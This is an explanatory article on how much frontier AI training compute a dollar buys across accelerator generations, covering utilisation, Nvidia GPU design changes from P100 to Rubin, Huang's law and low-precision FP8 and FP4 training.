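# How much more frontier AI training a dollar buys with each generation of accelerators

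## What does it mean to get more compute for the same money?

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs fit the training data. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition, which people in the field call *compute*. Frontier companies, those training the most capable models, spread this work over tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The price of compute has fallen for years because new generations of chips do more arithmetic per dollar. A company that kept its training budget flat could therefore still use more compute every few years.

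The size of the gain depends on what is counted, so the units need to be defined first. A new chip can be faster but also cost more and use more power, and the training software may leave much of the extra speed unused.

### Chips, operations and formats

The specialised chips are called *accelerators*. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which descend from graphics chips, are the best known. They compete with Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's Instinct line. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, lists more than 180 accelerators in its hardware database. A *generation* is a family of accelerators that share a design. Nvidia's Ampere generation includes the A100 (2020), Hopper includes the H100 (2022), and Blackwell includes the B200, GB200 and GB300. Rubin is the generation after Blackwell.

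A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measure an amount of work and FLOP/s measure speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. The two are easily confused, and a footnote in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, mistakenly defines FLOP as operations "per second". An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) FLOP/s, and Google's Gemini Ultra took roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

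A chip's data sheet gives its *peak throughput*, the highest FLOP/s it can reach. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 312 trillion for the A100 and 989 trillion for the H100, both for 16-bit numbers. A chip can have several peaks, because throughput depends on the *number format*, which sets how many bits (zeros and ones) store each number. Fewer bits make the numbers coarser and the arithmetic faster. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a rough rule that halving the bits doubles the throughput. Comparing an old chip at 16 bits with a new one at 4 bits therefore mixes the gain from using fewer bits with the gain from other improvements to the chip. Multiplying throughput by the number of bits gives *bit-operations per second*, which puts chips with different formats on one scale. Nvidia also publishes a second peak,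 twice as high, for matrices with zeros in two of every four places. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) uses the lower, "dense" figure, which is the right one for training that doesn't exploit those zeros.

Real training runs fall well short of the peak. The share they reach is the *model FLOP utilisation*, or MFU. Engineers count the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the system processes each second, and the formula in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) does the rest:

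MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s

Training takes about six FLOP per token for each parameter, or adjustable number in the network, plus a smaller amount for the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the six from one multiplication and one addition per parameter on the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, and about twice as much on the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameter. Systems often repeat some calculations to save memory, and MFU excludes those repeats. MFU drops whenever the arithmetic units have to wait for data from memory or results from another chip.

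The purchase price of an accelerator covers only the card or module. Its owner also needs servers, networking, storage, cooling, power delivery and a building, all of which Epoch AI leaves out when it estimates what a chip costs to make. *Total cost of ownership* includes the chip, these additions, electricity and repairs, spread over the years of use. Electricity for the chip itself is a modest part of the total. At 1,000 watts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of continuous running cost about $3,500, while the chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

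### From dollars to effective compute

Five factors link a budget to the training it buys:

**effective compute = spending × (peak FLOP/s per dollar) × seconds of useful life × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency**

Multiplying spending by peak throughput per dollar and by useful life gives the number of operations the chips could do if they ran at full speed until retirement. Multiplying that by utilisation, the share of peak throughput that training actually achieves, gives *physical compute*, a plain count of FLOP.

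*Effective compute* is the number of physical FLOP multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Researchers keep finding training methods that reach the same model quality with fewer operations. If today's method needs half the FLOP of the method in use at some reference date, algorithmic efficiency is 2, and every physical FLOP counts as two effective ones. In *GATE*, the reference date is the start of 2025. According to the model's documentation, a single number is a crude summary, since an improvement may help more at one scale of training than at another.

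*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a separate function for each of the two conversions. Hardware price performance turns an investment *i* into a number of operations, *b* = f_h(*i*). Algorithmic efficiency turns those operations into model performance, *p* = f_a(*b*). A better chip changes only f_h.

With algorithms held fixed, a hardware gain raises effective compute by the same factor as physical compute, because algorithmic efficiency multiplies both the old and new amounts and cancels in their ratio. Doubling effective compute does not necessarily make a model twice as good. How much *p* rises when *b* doubles has to be measured, because the identity does not determine it.

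### One H100, worked through

The appendix of *GATE* takes an H100 at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a price of $40,000. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so at peak the chip does 3.15 × 10²² FLOP a year, or about 8 × 10¹⁷ for each dollar of its price. (GATE rounds this to 10¹⁸.) Two assumptions are needed to go further. Let the chip work for four years, and let training turn 40% of its peak into useful arithmetic. Then

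8 × 10¹⁷ × 4 × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about twice the size of Gemini Ultra's, uses up about $80 million worth of chips. If the developer bought only $80 million of H100s, it would have 2,000 chips and the run would take four years. To finish in 100 days, it would need about 29,000 chips, which would cost about $1.2 billion. The run would use only 100 days of their four-year life, so the chips would still account for $80 million of its cost.

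If a new generation offers twice the throughput per dollar and nothing else changes, a dollar buys about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The same run uses up $40 million worth of chips, or the original $80 million pays for a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The result is the same whether the new chip is twice as fast at the old price or equally fast at half the price.

The inputs to this calculation are uncertain, including the chip's price. The main text of GATE gives about $30,000 for the same chip, and Epoch AI puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. At $26,000, the chips' share of the run's cost falls to about $52 million without a new generation of chips.

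Four years of use is a defensible but slightly generous assumption. Among leading chips from Nvidia's V100 onward, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with individual chips ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Because this period is measured from release, a chip bought a year later has less time left at the frontier. GATE instead removes 30% of the stock every year, a rate based on GPU failures in the Titan supercomputer. That implies an average life of 3.3 years and a cost of about $95 million.

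The 40% is the weakest assumption. It is a common target, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming above it. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), Nvidia's engineers came close, training DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 368 trillion FLOP/s per H100, or 37% of the 16-bit peak. But they used 8-bit arithmetic, whose peak is about twice as high, and they ran a tuned benchmark that forced an even spread of work across the chips.

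The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model in a production run on 6,144 GB300s that lasted 21.9 days. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% in steady running, measured against the 16-bit peak. The average over all steps was 18%, because the system took most of an hour to regain full speed after each of 103 recoveries. Only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that contributed to the final model. Failures, restarts, lost work and other uses of the cluster took the rest. That share rose to 92% for the last fifth of the steps, after the team relaunched the run with a set of fixes. Multiplying 18% by 77% shows that the run got about 14% of what its chips could have done at peak. A cruder estimate, which counts six FLOP for each of the 23.4 billion parameters Beam uses per token and multiplies by 23.8 trillion tokens, gives about 13% of that peak.

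At 14% utilisation, the cost in the H100 example rises from $80 million to roughly $230 million. Beam's percentage can't be applied directly to H100s, since both the chip and the model are different. Still, an error this large in utilisation would outweigh the whole gain from a generation that doubles throughput per dollar.

### What a new generation changes

When a new generation of accelerators goes on sale, only one of the five factors changes directly. The other four change through the choices buyers and engineers make in response.

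| Factor | Value in the H100 example | Effect of a new generation |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $80 million | None of its own; the buyer decides |
| Peak FLOP/s per dollar | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | Direct, through the chip's speed and price |
| Useful life | 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds (four years) | Indirect: better successors push older chips out of frontier training |
| Utilisation | 0.4 | Indirect: up or down, depending on whether memory, links and software keep pace |
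| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | Indirect: new hardware can make other model designs practical |

The clearest indirect effect is on *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that recent models of this type cost about a tenth as much to train as conventional models of equal quality. The difficulty is the data traffic between chips, because the experts sit on different chips and every token has to travel to its experts and back.

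Fast links connect the eight chips in an H100 server, but bandwidth between servers is about ten times lower. Nvidia's engineers spread DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts over groups of 64 chips, with four experts on each chip. On H100s, each group spans eight servers, and with standard communication software the traffic between them would take nearly half of each training step. A GB200 rack connects 72 chips by fast links, so the whole group fits inside it, and the bottleneck shifts to the CPUs that send the accelerators instructions. Nvidia sells these racks, so it has an incentive to emphasize this advantage. Its engineers also got the model to train well on H100s by using better communication software and overlapping the traffic with computation. The larger rack makes the design cheaper and easier to run, but the design doesn't require it. If developers adopt more efficient designs because of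 the new hardware, part of the hardware's benefit appears in the identity as algorithmic efficiency.

In *GATE*, better software improves all of a developer's chips, including those it already owns, while better hardware improves only the chips it buys from then on. Suppose a developer's existing chips supply 100 units of compute, and this year's budget would add 50 units of the old generation. If the new generation offers twice the throughput per dollar, the budget adds 100 units instead, and the total rises from 150 to 200, a gain of one third. Doubling algorithmic efficiency instead would have raised the total from 150 to the equivalent of 300. The whole fleet benefits from the better hardware only as the developer replaces its old chips.

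### Per chip, per dollar, per watt

Announcements of new accelerators usually lead with performance per chip. That figure matters to engineers, who would rather connect 10,000 fast chips than 30,000 slow ones, but it is a poor guide to how much compute a budget buys. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and its H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, about six times as much. According to Epoch AI, the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, which makes it about a hundred times as fast per chip. The per-chip speedup therefore overstates the buyer's gain by a factor of about six.

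The same mistake is possible with trends. Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.41 times a year), more chips (1.69 times) and longer training (1.53 times), with a small possible contribution from utilisation. The split is sound but doesn't include price, so the 1.41 can't be used as the yearly gain in compute per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives that gain separately, as 1.49 times a year since 2023.

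Performance per watt determines how much training fits into a data centre with a fixed power supply. Nvidia's B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100. Epoch AI observes that performance per watt and performance per dollar have risen at about the same rate over the years, so a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much power as it used to. That may be why people treat the two as interchangeable, but a new chip can improve one more than the other. If a chip had twice the speed of its predecessor, twice the price and one and a half times the power draw, performance per watt would rise by a third while performance per dollar of purchase price stayed the same. A company short of electricity would want that chip, but one short of money would gain only a smaller power bill for the same work.

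## What changes inside an accelerator from one generation to the next?

The main thing a new generation changes is peak throughput per dollar, and the throughput half of that ratio comes from a short multiplication. An Nvidia GPU repeats one block of circuitry, the *streaming multiprocessor* or SM, many times across the chip. In each tick of the clock an SM completes a fixed number of multiply-add steps, and each step counts as two operations. According to Nvidia (2020), the A100 has 108 SMs, each of which does 1,024 steps per tick on 16-bit numbers, and the clock runs at 1.41 billion ticks a second:

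108 × 1,024 × 2 × 1.41 × 10⁹ ≈ 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s

Designers can raise a chip's peak speed by adding streaming multiprocessors (SMs), making each SM do more per clock cycle, or increasing the clock speed. Smaller transistors, extra dies, matrix units, narrower number formats and higher power all raise it in one of these three ways. Memory and links affect how much of the peak speed is used, not the peak itself.

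### Seven accelerators compared

Throughput is in trillions of operations per second, for dense matrices.

| | P100 | V100 | A100 | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2016 | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Process | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 4 nm | 4 nm | 4 nm | 3 nm |
| Transistors (billions) | 15.3 | 21.1 | 54.2 | 80 | 208 | 208 | 336 |
| 64-bit | 5.3 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 34 | 40 | 1.4 | 33 |
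| 32-bit (TF32 from A100) | 10.6 | 15.7 | 156 | 495 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| 16-bit | 21.2 | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit (integer up to A100) | – | 62 | 624 | 1,979 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| 4-bit (integer on A100) | – | – | 1,248 | – | 10,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 16 | 16 or 32 | 40 | 80 | 186 | 278 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 0.72 | 0.90 | 1.56 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 | 19.2 to 22 |
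| Link speed (TB/s) | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 to 3.6 |
| Power (watts) | 300 | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,800 to 2,300 |

The H100 column uses the final specifications listed by Spheron, a GPU rental company, because Nvidia's launch article for the chip (Nvidia, 2022) gave rounded, preliminary throughput. Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 and GB300 describe whole racks and mostly give throughput for sparse matrices, which is double the dense rate. Dividing these figures by the rack's 72 chips, and halving the sparse ones, gives the dense rate per chip.

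The power figures for the newest chips are the least certain. The 1,200 watts for the GB200 comes from EvoKernel's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a third-party listing, and Rubin's range comes from AgentWiki, an even weaker source. The 1,100 watts is an estimate for the B300, the version of the GB300's GPU used in ordinary servers. Sources also disagree on Rubin's bandwidth per GPU. Nvidia lists 19.2 TB/s for memory and 3 TB/s for links, while Wccftech gives 22 and 3.6.

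### Smaller transistors, then more dies

A process name such as "7 nm" labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and each new process packs transistors more tightly. The V100 and A100 are almost the same size, at 815 and 826 square millimetres, but the A100 holds 2.6 times as many transistors.

Smaller transistors used to need proportionally less power, so a denser chip could run faster without getting hotter. Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues described this relationship, known as *Dennard scaling*, in 1974. Heat eventually set a limit, as Merritt (2023) explains in *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog. A new process still fits more transistors on a chip, but it no longer cuts the power each one needs by enough to offset the increase.

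Larger dies also helped for a while. The P100's die measured 610 square millimetres and the V100's was a third larger, but the A100 and H100 stayed at about the V100's size because the machines that print chips can expose only a limited area at once. With Blackwell, Nvidia put two dies in one package and joined them by a connection fast enough for software to treat the pair as a single GPU. Nvidia had already sold boards with several dies in the 2010s, such as the K80, but the K80's dies communicated through a relatively slow switch on the board (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Splitting a processor into smaller dies can also save money, because a defect then ruins less silicon.

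### Matrix units

In 2017 Nvidia's Volta generation introduced *Tensor Cores*, units that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. This saves energy that ordinary processors spend on work other than arithmetic. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a keynote by Nvidia's chief scientist, puts the energy needed to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its inputs at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A single 16-bit multiply-add uses 1.5 picojoules, so this overhead is twenty times the energy of the arithmetic. A Tensor Core instruction has the same overhead but does enough arithmetic to use about 110 picojoules, so the overhead is only roughly a fifth of the arithmetic energy. These figures are for an old 45 nm process, but their ratios explain why Nvidia designed units that do more arithmetic per instruction.

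Matrices also let a chip reuse its data. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, as Volta's Tensor Cores do, takes 64 multiply-adds but only 32 input numbers. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiply-adds and 2*n*² inputs, so larger matrices allow more arithmetic per number fetched. Each Tensor Core does 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle in the V100 and 256 in the A100. The A100 has half as many Tensor Cores in each SM, so the total rate per SM doubled, and it doubled again in the H100.

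Most of the V100's speedup over the P100 in 16-bit arithmetic comes from its Tensor Cores. With its ordinary units alone, the V100 reaches 31.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about one and a half times the P100's 21.2 trillion. Its Tensor Cores reach 125 trillion, about four times as many as the ordinary units. Both chips draw 300 watts. Tensor Cores speed up only matrix arithmetic, which makes up most of the computation in training a neural network.

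### Narrower numbers and sparse matrices

A multiplier circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, much as long multiplication does with digits, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. In Dally's figures, an 8-bit integer multiplication uses 0.2 picojoules and a 32-bit one uses 3.1, about fifteen times as much. The wires and memory that carry the numbers shrink only in proportion to the number of bits, which helps explain why data sheets usually show throughput only doubling when the bit width halves.

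Nvidia has added support for lower-precision arithmetic over successive generations. Pascal, the P100's generation, added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016. The A100 brought TF32, which accepts 32-bit inputs but multiplies them with the precision of a 16-bit format. Hopper added 8-bit floating point and a *transformer engine*, a combination of hardware and software that chooses between 8 and 16 bits for each layer and rescales the numbers to fit the 8-bit format's limited range. Blackwell added 4-bit floating point. A chip's speed in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic doesn't show whether a model trained that way is as good as one trained at 16 bits.

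The doubling rule fails when Nvidia gives one format more of the chip than another. The GB300 is 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 at 4 bits and no faster at 16. Its 64-bit rate, which matters for scientific simulation, fell by a factor of about 29, and its 8-bit integer rate by a factor of 30. Rubin widens the gap between formats. It is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at 16 bits and 3.5 times as fast at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports gains over Blackwell of 3.5 times for training and 5 times for inference (running a finished model). Compared with the GB300, Rubin's gain in 4-bit training is smaller, about 2.3 times.

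The doubled peak for sparse matrices dates from the A100, whose Tensor Cores can skip the zeros. Nvidia's method is to train the network normally, set half of its weights to zero and then train a little more to recover the lost accuracy. The finished model runs faster, but the main training run still happens at the dense rate. In 2020 Nvidia described faster training with sparse matrices as an active research area.

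### Memory, links and power

Moving a number can take far more energy than multiplying it. Dally gives 640 picojoules for reading a 32-bit word from external memory, about 50 for reading it from a large memory on the chip, and 5 from a small one beside the arithmetic unit. Designers therefore try to keep data close to the arithmetic units. The shared on-chip cache grew from 6 to 40 megabytes with the A100, and to 50 with the H100.

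Data that doesn't fit in the cache goes in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory dies in the same package as the processor. Its bandwidth is the number of parallel connections times the data rate of each. The A100 has 5,120 connections, each carrying 2.43 billion bits a second, for a total of 1,555 gigabytes a second at eight bits per byte. That is 73% more than the V100, from 25% more connections and a 38% higher rate on each. From the P100 to the GB200, bandwidth grew elevenfold while 16-bit throughput grew almost 120-fold, so memory bandwidth limits the speed of some training work.

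Nvidia's links between chips, called NVLink, improved in much the same way. The A100 nearly doubled the data rate of each pair of wires, which let Nvidia use half as many pairs per link and fit twelve links, up from six on the V100. The H100 has eighteen. The switches of the H100 generation can also add up numbers from several chips while passing them along, which reduces traffic when the chips combine their results. Rubin racks, like Blackwell racks, use these links to join 72 chips. Nvidia (2026) describes the processors, network, power supply and cooling of the Vera Rubin platform as a single design, with the data centre as the unit of computing.

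Higher power lets a chip switch more transistors, or switch them more often. Ordinary expansion cards can draw about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs that Del Sozzo and colleagues catalogued draw between 200 and 300. The fastest GPUs instead use a special module that can take more power, and the 72-chip racks use liquid cooling. The rated power of each year's top-performing GPUs has grown by 8.6% a year since 2007. Some of the added power has gone into clock speed. The H100's clock runs about 30% faster than the A100's, and the chip draws 75% more power.

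### How TPUs and Trainium differ

Google and Amazon rely on the same advances in manufacturing, memory and number formats, but they organise the arithmetic differently from Nvidia. A GPU divides its matrix work among many SMs, each of which also has general-purpose units. A TPU has one or a few large cores built around *systolic arrays*, grids of 128 × 128 or 256 × 256 multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. Each number that enters the grid is used in many multiplications before it leaves, so a TPU reuses data much more than Nvidia's Tensor Cores do. The design is less flexible, because software has to plan the flow of data in advance and a small or oddly shaped matrix leaves part of the grid idle.

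Amazon's Trainium chips also use systolic arrays, with separate engines for operations that aren't matrix multiplications. In networking, Nvidia's switches let any chip in a rack reach any other at full speed, whereas TPUs connect mainly to their nearest neighbours in a grid whose edges wrap around. Google joined as many as 4,096 TPU v4 chips this way. Messages between distant chips take several hops, but the design doesn't need switches to connect every pair of chips. Trainium2 chips also link to their neighbours, in groups of up to 64.

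### Splitting the gain at 16 bits

From the V100 to the A100, 16-bit throughput rose 2.5 times. The formula for peak throughput splits that into three factors:

1.35 (SMs) × 2 (work per SM per tick) × 0.92 (clock speed) ≈ 2.5

Nearly all of the A100's throughput gain over the V100 came from a denser process that fitted more circuitry into the same area. This made room for SMs that each did twice as much arithmetic, which accounted for most of the improvement but required more transistors. The A100 had 2.57 times as many transistors as the V100, and its throughput per transistor was about 3% lower. Power rose by a third, so throughput per watt improved 1.87 times.

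The step from the H100 to the GB200 was almost exactly as large, at 2.53 times, and came about differently. The manufacturing process barely changed. Nvidia used two dies, and each delivers 1.26 times the throughput of an H100:

2 (dies) × 1.26 (throughput per die) ≈ 2.53

Wccftech lists 208 billion transistors for the B200, the version of this GPU for ordinary servers. That is 104 billion per die, 30% more than the H100 has, so throughput per transistor again fell by about 3%. Power rose 1.71 times, so throughput per watt rose 1.47 times. The manufacturing process was nearly the same, so much of that gain must come from circuit design, and perhaps from running the transistors more gently. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia now publishes less detail about its chips, and it is hard to split Blackwell's gain reliably between SMs and clock speed. The throughput itself is also somewhat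 uncertain. EvoKernel lists 2,250 trillion operations per second for the GB200, where Nvidia's figures imply 2,500 trillion, and the lower number would reduce the throughput gain over the H100 to 2.3 times.

The table shows the same calculation for every step, to allow comparison with these two. The total gain is the transistor column times the column to its right, or equivalently the product of the last two columns.

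| Step | 16-bit throughput | Transistors | Throughput per transistor | Power | Throughput per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | 5.9× | 1.38× | 4.3× | 1.0× | 5.9× |
| V100 to A100 | 2.5× | 2.57× | 0.97× | 1.33× | 1.87× |
| A100 to H100 | 3.2× | 1.48× | 2.15× | 1.75× | 1.81× |
| H100 to GB200 | 2.5× | 2.60× | 0.97× | 1.71× | 1.47× |
| GB200 to Rubin | 1.6× | 1.62× | 0.99× | 1.5× to 1.9× | 0.8× to 1.1× |

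The two generations with large gains per transistor were Volta and Hopper. Volta's gain came from the Tensor Cores. For Hopper, Nvidia reports 22% more SMs, twice the work per SM and a clock about 1.3 times as fast, which multiply to the 3.2 in the table. Nvidia then doubles this for 8-bit numbers to get "approximately 6x". Without the faster clock, Hopper's gain per transistor would be about 1.65 times, still well above its successors' gains.

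In the other three steps, 16-bit throughput rose almost exactly in line with the number of transistors. But the cost of the added transistors can differ greatly. The A100's came from a denser process on a die of the same size, while the GB200 needed a second large die. Transistor count is also a crude way to judge a design, because some transistors go into caches, links and 4-bit arithmetic, which a 16-bit comparison doesn't measure. Rubin looks unimpressive here partly because Nvidia designed it for narrower formats.

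### Huang's law

Nvidia's own account gives much more credit to design. In his 2023 keynote, Dally showed the inference performance of a single Nvidia chip rising a thousandfold in ten years, from 3.94 trillion operations a second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. The magazine *IEEE Spectrum* named the trend "Huang's law" after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a *Wall Street Journal* column later popularised the name. Dally divided the gain into four parts:

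16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (manufacturing process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

The complex instructions are mainly those of the Tensor Cores and their forerunners. The manufacturing factor of 2.5 is surprisingly small, given that Nvidia moved from a 28 nm to a 5 nm-class process in that decade. The K20X's chip had 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, about eleven times as many. Dally doesn't derive the 2.5 in his slides, but the additional transistors must have helped with the other factors too, since the smaller process made room for the Tensor Cores. His breakdown is a reasonable list of the ideas behind the gain, but it doesn't show how much Nvidia would have gained from them without the extra transistors.

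Del Sozzo and colleagues object to the total, arguing that Huang's law gives a rate of progress nearly double what they find because it covers a small set of recent designs and mixes precisions from 16 bits down to 4, although lower-precision numbers can do less. They fitted exponential trends to the peak specifications of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and found that dense 16-bit throughput grew by 62% a year across the full range and by 69% among each year's top performers. At 69% a year, throughput grows by a factor of about 190 in ten years.

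Dally's version starts at 32 bits and ends at 8, but the same objection applies. His figure for the H100 is an 8-bit rate with sparsity. The chip's dense 16-bit rate is 989 trillion operations per second, which is 251 times the K20X's speed, or 74% growth a year. That is only slightly faster than the trend Del Sozzo and colleagues found for top performers. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from which precision is used and whether sparsity is included.

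Del Sozzo and colleagues don't hold the number format entirely fixed either. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the 16-bit trend uses 32-bit figures for the earlier chips and includes one halving of precision. Measured in bit-operations per second, which corrects for that, the gain from the K20X to the H100 is about 126 times. The trend also combines ordinary arithmetic with the matrix arithmetic done by Tensor Cores. This is the better choice for anyone buying chips to train neural networks, but it means the trend includes the one-off jump of 2017. Some earlier studies kept the two kinds of arithmetic separate, and their growth rates for 16-bit throughput were 26 to 37 percentage points lower.

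The more important disagreement is about whether these gains will continue. Merritt reports that Dally expects Huang's law to continue, with help from still simpler number formats, sparser networks and better memory and communication circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that formats can keep narrowing at this pace. Their view is better supported on that point, since the width of a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before reaching one bit.

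## Does lower numerical precision count as more compute?

A GB300 can do 2,500 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, but switching from 16 bits to 4 gives a developer far less than six times as much useful training compute. Only part of each training step speeds up, and the lower precision can make a model learn less from the same data.

### What a number loses with its bits

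Arithmetic on narrower numbers needs less circuitry, so halving the bits roughly doubles throughput, but the numbers lose range and resolution. A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits, which set how large or small it can be, and mantissa bits, which set how many values it can take between one power of two and the next. BF16, a common 16-bit format for training, has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. The 8-bit format E4M3 has four and three, and its largest value is 448. Blackwell's 4-bit format has two and one, so apart from the sign it can store only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

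In a lower-precision format, values too large for the range get stuck at its limit, and very small ones become zero. This matters most for *gradients*, the numbers used to adjust each parameter, because many of them are tiny. If rounding keeps pushing gradients in the same direction, the errors add up over a long run. In bad cases the *loss*, the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce, starts to rise. Engineers call this *divergence* and usually have to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

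### How engineers limit the damage

The main remedy for the small range is *block scaling*, which divides a short block of numbers by a shared scale factor before rounding and multiplies by it afterwards. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.012. Dividing by 0.002 turns it into 6, the top of the 4-bit range. Another number in the block, 0.0043, becomes 2.15, rounds to 2 and comes back as 0.004. A third, 0.0004, becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. Without the scale factor, all three would have rounded to zero.

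Nvidia's version, NVFP4, stores an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers and one more scale factor for the whole matrix, so each number takes up about 4.5 bits. The MXFP4 format shares a scale factor among 32 numbers and restricts it to powers of two, so the largest number in a block may scale to just above 3, leaving the two largest 4-bit values, 4 and 6, unused. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in each format. Compared with a 16-bit run, the loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as the NVFP4 model.

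Multiplying matrices involves adding up thousands of products, and the running total needs more bits than the inputs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) found that the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, kept only about 14 bits when summing 8-bit products. This caused errors of up to nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 products. DeepSeek fixed this by moving the partial sum to 32-bit registers after every 128 products.

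The parameters need a precise master copy for a similar reason. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.008 apart, so adding an update of 0.001 to a parameter equal to 1 leaves it unchanged. DeepSeek and Nvidia keep the master copy in 32 bits and convert it to the narrow format for each multiplication.

At 4 bits, Nvidia adds two more techniques. *Stochastic rounding* turns 2.15 into 2 with a probability of 85% and into 3 with a probability of 15%, so the average result is still 2.15. Nvidia uses it only for gradients, because in tests on a smaller model it made training diverge when applied to parameters or to the data passing between layers. A *Hadamard transform* mixes the numbers in a group, which spreads a very large value over its neighbours so that it no longer determines the scale for all of them.

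Even with these techniques, some layers stay at 16 bits. Nvidia's models diverged when every linear layer (the layers that do most of the matrix multiplication) ran at 4 bits, and the last few layers were the most sensitive.

### From 32 bits to 8

Developers originally trained neural networks with 32-bit numbers. In 2016, Nvidia hardware replaced software emulation of 16-bit arithmetic (Del Sozzo and colleagues), and its 2017 Tensor Cores could add up 16-bit products in 32 bits. Sixteen bits then remained normal for years. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's Llama 3 series as an example of frontier models trained in BF16, a 16-bit format.

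The H100 had offered 8-bit floating point since 2022, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that no open-source large model had used it for training before DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Closed developers may have done so earlier without publishing. The two-year gap still shows that a data sheet can list a new format's peak speed long before developers learn to use it.

DeepSeek-V3's engineers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens and ran the three matrix multiplications of each linear layer, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, in 8 bits. Each group of 128 activations (the values passing between layers) had its own scale factor, as did each 128 × 128 block of parameters. They kept the embeddings, output head, expert router, normalisation and attention at 16 or 32 bits. They also sent some data between chips in 8 bits, which reduced traffic.

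DeepSeek tested the lower precision on two smaller models, with about 16 and 230 billion parameters, training each on roughly a trillion tokens. Their losses stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit baseline, which DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training. This is good evidence for the method, though each test used less than a tenth of the tokens in the final run.

*To FP8 and Back Again*, first released in 2024 and later revised, is more sceptical. It argues that DeepSeek would not have had to write special software if earlier 8-bit methods had been stable enough to save money. It also calls for stricter tests of whether new methods match BF16, including on less familiar models and settings. The argument about earlier methods is convincing. Blackwell's Tensor Cores now support block scaling, which removes some of the extra work that DeepSeek had to do on Hopper chips.

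### Training at 4 bits

The main experiment in Nvidia's 2025 paper was the first long 4-bit training run on record. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model's loss stayed within 1% of an 8-bit baseline for most of the run, but the gap grew to slightly over 1.5% near the end, when the training schedule reduced the size of each update. Nvidia kept the network's first two and last eight blocks, which contained 16% of the linear layers, in BF16.

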